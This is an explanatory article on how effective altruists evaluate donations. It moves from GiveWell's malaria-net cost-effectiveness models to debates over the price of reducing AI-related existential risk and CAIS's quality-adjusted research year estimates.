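# How effective altruists evaluate donations to AI safety

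## How effective altruists evaluate a donation

Effective altruism is a movement and a way of reasoning that uses evidence and comparison to find how money and time can do the most good. Its followers give mainly to global health, animal welfare and work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. In each field they ask how much good a donation would do compared with the best other use of the same money. A group of Oxford academics coined the movement's name in 2011, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, but the method is somewhat older.

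Much of the moral argument comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In a 1972 essay, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Singer imagined someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer drew from this case the general principle that people who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do it. The duty doesn't depend on distance, so a child dying of a preventable disease in another country has the same claim to help as the child in the pond.

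That is a reason to give, but it doesn't settle where to give. A group of donors tried to work this out for their own money and found that it was a full-time job. In 2007 two of them, Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, left their jobs to found GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The test in GiveWell's *Quick Start Guide* is how much good a charity accomplishes with each donation, in lives saved or improved. Some other evaluators look only at a charity's finances, such as its overhead.

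GiveWell compared charities, and its project GiveWell Labs went on to compare whole problems. GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, a partnership with the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* also inspired Tuna and Moskovitz, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*.

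### The next dollar

Effective altruists try to judge the marginal donation, meaning the next dollar given, rather than the average dollar already given. The two can differ greatly in how much good they do. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by the effective altruist careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of mass immunisation of children. It is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor probably has better options.

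Effective altruists judge the next dollar donated by its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the donation and what would have happened without it. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys insecticide-treated bed nets, to cover the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. The money will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will add only about 46 million. Without the grant, the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets in the country. GiveWell now expects it to spend that sum on delivery.

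The same question is harder to answer for research. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who wins a grant for a line of work that ten other teams are also pursuing. If one of those teams would have reached her results anyway, the grant has achieved much less than her publications suggest.

Nobody knows in advance what a grant will do, so effective altruists reason in expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They also put probabilities on smaller questions about a grant. With a $9.6 million grant for nets in Ituri, a province of the DRC, GiveWell (2026) published dated forecasts that readers can check later. The forecasts include an 80% chance that the campaign begins by December 2026 and a 35% chance that the charity spends at least 10% less than its budget.

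Evaluators need a common unit to compare a programme that saves children with one that raises incomes. GiveWell uses the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) values averting the death of a child under five from malaria at 116 of these units, and that of an older person at 73. GiveWell calls these numbers moral weights, and data alone cannot settle them. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Against Malaria Foundation comprehensive summary*, the benefit of saving one life ranges from 20 to 267 wellbeing-years. A wellbeing-year is one extra point of life satisfaction, out of ten, for one person for one year. Much of that range depends on which philosophical view of death is used.

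GiveWell also publishes its reasoning, a list of ways it could be wrong, and often its spreadsheets. One item on the 2023 list for nets was that it had focused too little on checking its old predictions. It has since begun to publish "lookbacks", which compare what its staff expected of selected grants with what happened, as GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* describes.

### From the price of a net to the cost of a life

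To estimate a project's effect, a donor needs a theory of change, which states the chain of steps from the project's work to the good it aims to do. For bed nets, the chain is short. Money buys nets, a campaign delivers them to households, children sleep under them, mosquitoes bite those children less, and fewer of them die of malaria. The donor then assigns a number to each step to estimate cost-effectiveness, which is the good done, measured in a stated unit, divided by the cost.

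The campaign funded by the Ituri grant, for example, will distribute 4.4 million nets. In December 2024, GiveWell set aside about $10 million to buy them, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*. The later $9.6 million pays for distributing them, so each delivered net costs roughly $4.50.

Protecting a young child costs more than delivering a net, because some nets go unused and most of the people who sleep under the rest are over five. In GiveWell's 2023 figures for Uganda, a net cost $4.25, people used 63% of the nets, 1.8 people slept under each net in use, and 17% of the population was under five. Dividing the cost of a net by these three numbers gives about $22 for each young child sleeping under a net. GiveWell's estimate for Ituri is $24. That price includes both buying and delivering the nets, whichever part a grant pays for.

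At $24 each, $9.6 million reaches 400,000 young children. About 24% of them would have slept under a net anyway. The nets give 1.5 years of cover, malaria kills about 1.1% of the province's under-fives each year, and nets cut those deaths by about half. So:

400,000 × 0.76 × 1.5 years × 0.011 × 0.5 ≈ 2,500 deaths averted

That is about $3,800 for each death averted. Counting only the young children's deaths averted, the grant is 9 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, which in its 2023 and 2024 reports was giving cash to poor people with no conditions attached. Those deaths averted make up 63% of the benefits in the model. Deaths averted among older people make up another 17%, and the rest comes from the higher incomes that children spared malaria may earn as adults. With all these benefits included, the grant is about 14 times as cost-effective as the benchmark.

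GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and downsides outside the main model and subtracts 25% for factors specific to the grantee. It subtracts another 1% for the grant's effect in drawing in other money, and 4% for "funging", which means displacing money that another funder would have spent. It saw only a 5% chance that anyone else would have paid for this campaign. The result is 16 times the benchmark, or $3,700 per life saved. This is close to the earlier $3,800 because counting the older people saved roughly offsets the deductions.

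GiveWell compares such a multiple with its funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will make a grant. In May 2026 the bar was 6 times the benchmark. The $276 million grant also came out at about 16 times the benchmark and was expected to avert 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each.

These inputs rest on very different kinds of evidence. The table gives GiveWell's best guess for each input in Ituri and the middle half of its range. The fourth column shows how the final multiple would change if only that input varied across its range.

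| Input | Best guess | Middle half of range | Final multiple | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per young child reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21 to 13 | Budgets, surveys of net use |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18 to 14 | Thin survey data and judgement |
| Years of cover | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11 to 21 | Field studies of how nets wear out |
| Yearly malaria deaths among under-fives | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6 to 25 | Mortality models, adjusted by judgement |
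| Cut in malaria deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13 to 19 | Randomised trials, adjusted |
| Grantee factors | −25% | −50% to 0% | 11 to 21 | Mostly judgement |

Only one row comes from randomised trials, and for it GiveWell relies mainly on a 2018 review by Pryce and colleagues that pooled 23 of them. GiveWell still has to use some judgement, because the trials tested an older kind of net that needed fresh insecticide from time to time, and mosquitoes have since grown more resistant to insecticides.

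The death rate is the row that matters most. Records of causes of death are poor in the places where malaria is worst, so GiveWell combines estimates from several statistical models, then adds deaths that malaria helped to cause but that the models attribute to other causes. In 2023 it assumed 0.75 such deaths for every death attributed to malaria, and called the number a highly uncertain best guess. The ranges in the 2023 report are also rough, since they express how unsure GiveWell's own staff felt about each input.

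So the $3,700 estimate depends a good deal on opinion, and effective altruists mostly know this. Karnofsky warned in 2011 against taking expected-value estimates literally. The Life You Can Save, the charity evaluator that Singer founded, calls its own figures "highly approximate" in *Against Malaria Foundation* and never recommends a charity based on them alone.

Still, evidence could show fairly soon whether these guesses are wrong. GiveWell plans to review surveys of the Ituri nets 9, 18 and 27 months after the campaign. For the larger grant, it tested the effect of nets again, as *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains. Congolese provinces hold their campaigns at different times, so GiveWell's researchers could compare nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. They found fewer infections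 and child deaths on the side with new nets, broadly in line with earlier predictions. This research takes a lot of labour, and GiveWell (2026) has 15 researchers on malaria alone, who together work more than 20,000 hours a year.

### Choosing between problems

Estimates like these work for programmes whose effects somebody can count. A choice between malaria, factory farming and AI needs something coarser. Around 2013 Karnofsky proposed rating problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, soon gave the three factors definitions that fit together mathematically. 80,000 Hours uses that version, under slightly different names:

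- Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Solvability (or tractability) = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and gives the good done per extra dollar. In an invented example, solving a problem completely would save a million years of healthy life, doubling the effort on it would solve 10% of it, and the world now spends $10 million on it. Doubling the effort would cost another $10 million and save 100,000 healthy years, or $100 per healthy year. If the world were already spending $1 billion, the same progress would cost $10,000 per healthy year.

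Neglectedness is in the formula because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of funding produces about as much progress as the last. The differences between problems are also huge. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, more than a thousandfold difference. 80,000 Hours therefore scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores.

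The framework is easy to misuse. Someone can make a problem look better by defining it narrowly. For example, "malaria" will score higher than "global health", even though global health includes malaria. A problem may also be neglected for good reasons, for instance because those who looked at it saw no way to make progress. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the definitions give neglectedness too much weight. Solvability is usually the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast, and when a problem needs new techniques, the score is a judgement call. According to the blog essay *Effective Altruism*, few people fill in the equation, though it shapes how effective altruists think about doing good. That seems right, and the equation's main practical effect is to make donors ask who else is already funding a problem.

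### Hits-based giving

A donor who looks for neglected problems will mostly find ones without randomised trials. Karnofsky (2016) argued for funding them anyway in *Hits-based giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that are likely to fail, because a few large successes may justify funding them all.

A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, so a donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. Karnofsky argued that past philanthropy gives donors reason to prefer the gamble, because one success on the scale of the largest past ones could outweigh a great many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that helped to start the Green Revolution,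 which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

Good evidence takes a long and well-funded effort to produce, so a funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and paid for. Attempts to influence policy or scientific research are also hard to test in a way that predicts success. Karnofsky proposed that a funder instead ask how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much harm it would do if it turned out to be misguided. He said the funder should also know the field deeply, or trust someone who does. It need not follow expert opinion, but it should worry if no expert agrees with it. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders would often think such a funder overconfident and underinformed, and that they would sometimes be right.

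One worry is that a funder can excuse any failure as one of the expected 90%. Even if the funder judges the odds perfectly, ten independent grants with a 10% chance each will all fail about 35% of the time, so a run of failures is weak evidence about the funder's skill. The historical examples don't settle the matter either, because they were picked out after they had succeeded. Karnofsky conceded that survivorship bias was possible, but replied that the examples did not come from a huge pool of candidates. The essay *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of the success rate, with $1,500 for whoever would carry it out.

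### Why many turned to AI

AI safety covers research, policy work, advocacy and training meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Few problems are larger in scale if advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The problem is larger still for those who accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main moral consideration today, or the main one. 80,000 Hours, which takes this view, uses a scoring table that treats a 0.01% cut in the risk of extinction as equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year, but it warns that such conversions are extremely uncertain. The problem was also neglected, and for years only a few small institutes and a handful of private donors addressed it. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, adds that there is an economic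 reason to expect neglect, because AI companies collect the rewards of moving fast while much of the risk falls on other people.

Effective altruists took longer to argue out whether the danger was real and whether money could reduce it. Karnofsky changed his mind and led Open Philanthropy to give catastrophic risks much more weight. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that from 2019 a research team there examined hypotheses that one early summary put as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team wanted public write-ups on AI like GiveWell's on bed nets, so that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the staff could still find the mistakes. Its reports dealt largely with the size and timing of the danger rather than the effect of particular grants. To judge that effect, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less useful when the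 goal is as hard to measure as a lower chance of catastrophe, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other.

Coefficient Giving, which took that name in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety with roots in effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations from many donors and makes mostly small grants, often to individual researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) directs money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give.

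## What a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth paying for

A donor who wants to compare AI safety with bed nets needs a unit of risk that converts into lives. Effective altruists mostly use the basis point, an absolute reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of existential catastrophe. Few single projects could plausibly achieve that much, so some people prefer the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the same probability, or one hundredth of a basis point.

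If the risk of catastrophe from AI is 10%, an absolute cut of one basis point lowers it to 9.99%. A relative cut of 0.01% is only a tenth as large and lowers it to 9.999%. People easily confuse the two. When Linch Zhang, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed in *.01% Fund* (2022) to pay for projects that could each cut the risk by a basis point, a reader had to ask which kind of 0.01% Zhang meant.

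Another reader pointed out that the size of an absolute reduction depends on all the other risks. Suppose a project eliminates a 1% risk from pandemics. If nothing else threatens humanity, the total risk falls from 1% to zero, a reduction of 100 basis points. If humanity also faces an independent 99% risk from AI, the total falls from 99.01% to 99%, a reduction of one basis point. The reader preferred to measure the relative increase in the chance of survival, which is about 1% in both cases. Zhang found the argument reasonable but had chosen absolute units, partly for simplicity. Absolute units are better for counting lives, because preventing a pandemic saves few lives if something else would soon kill the same people.

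### From risk to lives

About eight billion people are alive today. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, one basis point is worth 800,000 expected lives, and one microdoom is worth 8,000. The essay *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) prices these lives at $5,000 each, roughly what GiveWell's top charities need to save one. By that standard a microdoom is worth $40 million, and a basis point is worth a hundred times as much:

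8 billion × 0.0001 × $5,000 = $4 billion

The break-even price is $4 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Donors who care only about people alive today, and who trust both estimates equally, should choose risk reduction over bed nets if it costs less than that. At the $3,700 to $4,100 per life saved in GiveWell's latest grants for nets, the break-even price falls to about $3 billion to $3.3 billion.

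Adjusting for age would lower the price by up to about a third. Nets mostly save young children, while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages, and GiveWell's moral weights give less value to averting an older person's death. The price would also be lower if some people survived the catastrophe.

An early catastrophe would raise the price worth paying to reduce the risk, because a child saved by a net would have less time to live. A reader made this point in reply to SoGive, a British organisation that advises donors. If saving a child normally adds 40 years of life and the world will end in five, nets do an eighth as much good as they seem to. But this makes a large difference only if an early catastrophe is close to certain. With a 10% chance that the world ends in five years, the expected gain falls from 40 years to 36.5. Counting future generations could raise the price enormously,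 depending on how a donor values them.

### Zhang's question

In November 2021 Zhang asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, how much the movement should be willing to pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one basis point. The answer could rule out whole fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. If a basis point is worth $100 million, eliminating that risk is worth only $1 million.

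Zhang's own answer was $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Zhang was comfortable funding a project with a solid estimate of $100 million, and leaned towards paying about $300 million if the opportunity was time-sensitive. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding the project for now, though it might deserve more research and some seed money. The range works out to $125 to $1,250 per expected present life saved, roughly a thirtieth to a third of GiveWell's $3,700.

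The same prices can in theory be applied to a small grant. At $100 million per basis point, lowering the risk by one microdoom (one in a million) costs $1 million, so a $100,000 grant to a researcher needs to lower it by one in ten million. That reduction would save 800 lives in expectation, but nobody could observe a change that small, and Zhang doubted that anyone could make robust estimates at that scale.

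Other people reached their answers in different ways:

- Zach Stein-Perlman began with $50 million as a price at which well-chosen grants could surely buy a basis point. He then asked whether he would take that much away from existing work in exchange for one, and came down to $25 million.
- Simon Skade imagined that the movement had $50 billion and lost $2 billion of it. He guessed that the risk over the next century would rise from 10% to 10.13%, which gives $154 million per basis point.
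- William Kiely started from a belief held by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, that grants from the LTFF did 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as grants from a global health fund. Kiely assumed that the health grants saved a child's life for $4,250, so the LTFF would save one for $42.50 to $425. Multiplying by 800,000 gives $34 million to $340 million per basis point.

Kiely called this a "wrong method", because it begins with the conclusion. Anyone who divides the result by 800,000 simply gets Todd's belief back.

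In September 2022 Zhang added a warning to the *.01% Fund* proposal, which used the same prices. The estimates were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust", and Zhang now saw more reasons to raise the estimated cost of reducing risk than to lower it. Zhang also had no real plans to launch the fund. It would mostly have supported work outside AI safety, because Zhang thought that asking for a stated number of basis points of risk reduction was less useful where nobody had a clear picture of what would help.

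### Cotra's last dollar

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained a much higher figure in January 2021 in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Cotra had been trying to estimate the value of the foundation's "last dollar". If a funder takes its best opportunities first, the last dollar it gives away will do the least good. Since a dollar spent today can't be spent at the end, the funder should pay now for everything that would do more good per dollar than the last dollar, and save the rest.

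In global health, Open Philanthropy already had a floor for that value. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, could absorb more money than the foundation had without becoming much less effective. Cotra wanted a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", something that could take billions of dollars and still reduce existential risk by a reasonable amount. AI safety didn't fit because the field was small, most of the work was thinking, which costs little, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure it could find enough projects to fund. Biotechnology, by contrast, is expensive, and many scientists already work in it.

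So Cotra priced research that would speed up the response to a new pathogen. Developing and distributing a vaccine or antiviral drug took several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending might cut this to a month or a few weeks. The money could pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, for instance, or for tools that sequence a virus where it first appears. Cotra expected humanity to develop the ability to respond this quickly eventually, so the money would only bring it forward. If it came in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit would be avoiding some fraction of one year's existential risk from pathogens.

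The result was about $200 trillion per "world saved", which is less than two years of the world's economic output. Dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point, or $25,000 for each present life the research is expected to save. If donors count only present lives, this research looks about five times worse than a charity that saves a life for $5,000. It is the better choice only for donors who give considerable weight to future people.

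Cotra meant the estimate to be conservative and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time. The estimate was supposed to show that Open Philanthropy could spend a very large sum on existential risk without the money becoming nearly useless. Cotra was also starting a second estimate, focused on AI, that would spread the money over about ten kinds of work. The $20 billion figure is therefore a poor guide to what an AI safety donor should accept. A donor who used it as a limit would pay up to 20 times the top of Zhang's range.

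### What risk reduction is worth and what it costs

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026), which SoGive commissioned a few years earlier, is the most useful treatment of these prices. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued that people had confused the value of reducing risk with what it costs to do so. Sempere once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 in better mental health and productivity, but it would be silly to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500.

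A reduction in risk can be worth far more to society than a donor should pay for it. US government agencies generally value a life at $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, the economist Charles Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), society would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of one person dying, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. Applying the US figure to everyone in the world would make a reduction of one basis point worth $8 trillion, or 2,000 times the $4 billion at which it breaks even with health charities. That may be a good argument for governments to spend far more on AI safety, but it gives a donor no reason to pay $8 trillion, or even $4 billion, when someone else offers the same reduction for $100 million.

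A donor can use the $4 billion price to choose between AI safety and bed nets. A donor who has already chosen AI safety should ask what else the money could buy within that field, and the answer depends on how much is available. A reader of Zhang's proposal noticed that at $1 billion per basis point, lowering the risk by one percentage point would cost $100 billion, probably more than the whole movement had.

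Sempere turned this limit into a threshold. He assumed that funders had $3 billion to $15 billion for reducing existential risk, that the risk was 7% to 30%, and that they would gladly spend all of the money to eliminate the risk. With $9 billion and a risk of 18%, for example, they could afford $5 million for each of the 1,800 basis points. The full calculation gave an average of about $5.4 million per basis point, and Sempere thought funders should be eager to fund any project at that price.

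For an upper limit, Sempere imagined a project that employed 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and prevented an otherwise certain catastrophe. That came to about $3 billion per basis point. He would reject any project that costs more than this per basis point, because even the whole of humanity couldn't scale it up enough to solve the problem. He set a benchmark between the two limits at $26.7 million, the median from a rough model of what technical AI safety research achieves.

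### SoGive's thresholds

SoGive wanted a standard for identifying the best charities working on existential risk. Using its standard for health charities, £5,000 per life saved, it calculated that reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) was worth up to £4 billion, counting only people alive today. Including the largest number of future lives it considered plausible raised the figure to £2.5 × 10^55, far more than all the money in the world. Neither figure helped much in choosing the best charities, because nearly all the good ones might meet either standard.

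SoGive then took the median of the answers to Zhang's question and a few other estimates. The median was about $1 billion, so SoGive proposed a tentative standard of £750 million per basis point. It warned that the estimates were too weak to settle the most important decisions and recommended a proper survey of funders, charities and experts. It also suggested applying the standard to broad categories of work, because few projects publish an estimate and outsiders have no reliable way to make one.

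The table converts the main prices into dollars or pounds per expected present life.

| Price | Per basis point | Per expected present life | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even with health charities | $4 billion | $5,000 | Cost of saving a life elsewhere |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 | Judgement about existing grants |
| Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | $42.50 to $425 | A belief about the LTFF |
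| Cotra | $20 billion | $25,000 | Model of pathogen research |
| SoGive, tentative standard | £750 million | About £940 | Median of other people's answers |
| Sempere, eager to fund | $5.4 million | About $7 | Available money and total risk |
| Sempere, upper limit | About $3 billion | About $3,750 | Largest effort humanity could make |

### How much evidence is behind the prices

Several of these prices fall between $100 million and $1 billion, but much of this agreement comes from people using the same information. Zhang worked backwards from at least one project that funders had recently become willing to support, despite little new evidence about it. Kiely worked backwards from Todd's opinion of the LTFF. Thomas Kwa, another effective altruist, drew up a private list of prices for many kinds of work and, according to Sempere, derived them from Zhang's. SoGive's median includes Zhang's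 answer and Kiely's. People who answered in the public discussion could also read earlier answers before writing their own.

Zhang warned in 2022 that if too much later work relied on these numbers, it would probably cause an information cascade, in which people repeat an early guess until it looks like a consensus. SoGive quoted the warning in full and then based its standard on the same discussion, though it called the standard tentative.

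The median also has no clear meaning because it mixes answers to different questions. Sempere's entries in SoGive's list start at $99 billion per basis point because they estimate what survival is worth, including to future people. Stein-Perlman's $25 million concerns what a donor can buy. Someone who suggested $1 billion as a "very rough gut estimate" added that the movement was already funding projects that were definitely more cost-effective.

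Prices inferred from existing grants also can't show whether those grants were good value. If funders have been paying too much, donors who use those prices as a standard will overpay too. Cotra's estimate is less exposed to this problem because it is based on what a particular kind of research might achieve, but it concerns pathogens rather than AI. Sempere's lower threshold is based on budgets and total risk, and the risk figure is a subjective guess.

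No major funder of AI safety appears to have published its own price per basis point in 2025 or 2026. Claire Zabel, a longtime grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, gave one reason in a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, which is that AI changes faster than global health, so funders have to revise their estimates more often and each estimate is useful for less time. Sempere published his thresholds in July 2026, but they were already old, and he doubted he would make the effort again given how idiosyncratic funding institutions are.

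A price goes out of date when the money available or the level of risk changes, even if the original reasoning was sound. In Sempere's calculation, doubling the money available would raise the price funders should be eager to pay from $5.4 million to $10.8 million per basis point, while doubling the risk instead would lower it to $2.7 million.

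## Models that trace money to reduced risk

A price per basis point of risk reduction only helps donors who can estimate how many basis points a project will achieve. GiveWell can multiply quantities that somebody has measured, at least roughly. People who model AI safety have to estimate how a salary or a campaign budget changes the probability of catastrophe, and nobody has measured the last step in that chain. Some modellers assume a total reduction in risk and divide it among the people in the field. Others guess a value for each step of a single project. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, counted the research a programme would produce but did not convert it into a reduction in risk.

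### Dividing a reduction among the workforce

The 2023 essay that valued a microdoom at $40 million also used three models to estimate how many microdooms one more person in AI safety would avert. Its author called the models extremely naive and simple. All three assume the field starts with 350 people.

In the first, returns diminish logarithmically as the workforce grows. The author assumed that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. One more career then averts 49 microdooms, which appears to come from this formula:

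0.20 × ln(351 ÷ 350) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496

The result is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field. With 3,500 people instead of 350, the effect of one more career falls from 49 microdooms averted to about 5. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites a count of about 1,100 people in September 2025, which gives about 16. The ideal size of the field matters much less. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the original result only from 49 to 35. The formula also oddly implies that the first 350 people have already cut the risk by 10 percentage points, half of what 100,000 could ever achieve.

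The second model credits the existing 350 people with the same 10 points, this time as an explicit assumption, and divides the credit unevenly. It uses a Pareto distribution in which the top 10% of people have 90% of the impact. The published mean is 286 microdooms per person (10 percentage points divided by 350). The median is only 31, and even the 90th percentile, 269, is below the mean.

The published percentiles don't quite fit the assumption that the top tenth of people have 90% of the impact. Under that assumption, the other 315 people would average 32 microdooms each, but the percentiles imply about 47, which leaves the top tenth with 85%. This discrepancy matters less than the choice between the mean and the median. A donor who can't tell in advance who will be exceptional should use the mean. But the mean of 286 microdooms is for people already in the field, and it applies to the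 next person only if newcomers are as good as the existing staff and have equally valuable work left to do.

The third model is linear. Growing from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, so each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10 microdooms.

None of these models includes a cost, but adding one is easy. Suppose a career lasts 30 years and costs $100,000 a year, or $3 million in all. A microdoom then costs about $60,000 in the logarithmic model and $290,000 in the linear one. Even the higher figure equals $29 million per basis point, well below the $100 million to $1 billion that Zhang was prepared to pay.

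This apparently strong case for funding AI safety depends on the total risk reduction that the author assumed. The models start with a risk above 20%, of which people can remove 10 or 20 percentage points. If the true reduction is half as large, every result halves. The author's conclusion that each model gives at least one microdoom per person doesn't hold for someone who starts with a low risk. In a 2023 tournament that Hazem cites, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. If 100,000 people could eliminate all of that risk, the 351st would avert 0.94 microdooms in the logarithmic model. If 10,000 people could do it, each newcomer in the linear model would avert 0.4.

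In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere also started with the whole field, but used ranges for his inputs. He assumed that the AI safety community had reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, and that it had 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and had worked for three to seven years on average. This gave a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduced. Sempere preferred this approach because it is easier to have intuitions about the effect of a whole field than about the much smaller effect of one researcher. SoGive suspected that all four inputs were off, and three of its four corrections would make risk reduction cheaper.

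A range that spans a factor of 700 conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure of 49, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two charities. Sempere thought it more promising to estimate intermediate outputs, such as quality-adjusted research papers.

### Counting research instead of risk

CAIS had tried something similar in July 2023, using a unit called the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist who has average ability in machine learning and is at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

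Other work counts for more or less than this standard year. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of one. CAIS gave research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden in a model, ten times the relevance of adversarial robustness. It gave some topics no relevance at all. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* has the formula for one participant:

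QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work for 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. That comes to 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

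CAIS then added the other factors one at a time, and the estimates changed greatly. The estimate for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme with scholarships for secondary school students, began at 15 QARYs per $1 million. It rose to 39 when CAIS allowed for the participants' likely careers, and to 340 when it allowed for their ability and choice of topic. It then fell to 4.7 when CAIS allowed for productivity, people leaving AI, and the delay before the students would do any research. The estimate for undergraduate research stipends rose from 560 to 18,000, then fell to 340.

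The final results, with those for professional programmes from a companion analysis, were:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
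| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

CAIS estimated that one year of a scientist's time could be worth 84 research years. It assumed the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these factors gives 100, and small deductions for time and productivity reduce it to 84.

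The social event did so well because it cost about $15 per person and many of the guests were professors. CAIS assumed that each guest's later research would shift very slightly towards safety. People who had run such events estimated the size of the shift by guessing what participants worked on before and afterwards. Nobody had surveyed the participants. One reader complained that CAIS had turned these intuitions into a ranking without showing where they came from, and CAIS agreed that the process was far from perfect. The event also cost only $5,200 in total, so it couldn't absorb a $1 million donation, and CAIS itself pointed out that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes.

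### The 20% discount

CAIS treated research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. It reasoned that a new subfield often grows exponentially at first, so starting it a year earlier might leave it with 20% more researchers. It also thought 30% was plausible. Others think later research is more valuable, because they believe the most useful safety research needs more advanced models than exist today.

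The choice of discount rate strongly affects any comparison of students with professionals. A student two years into an undergraduate degree might finish a PhD in about eight years. At a 20% discount, one research year today is worth about six research years starting eight years from now (1 ÷ 0.8⁸). If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one research year today would be worth only 0.23 of those later years (1 ÷ 1.2⁸). Relative to research done today, the student's research is therefore worth about 26 times as much if research gains 20% in value each year as it is at a 20% discount.

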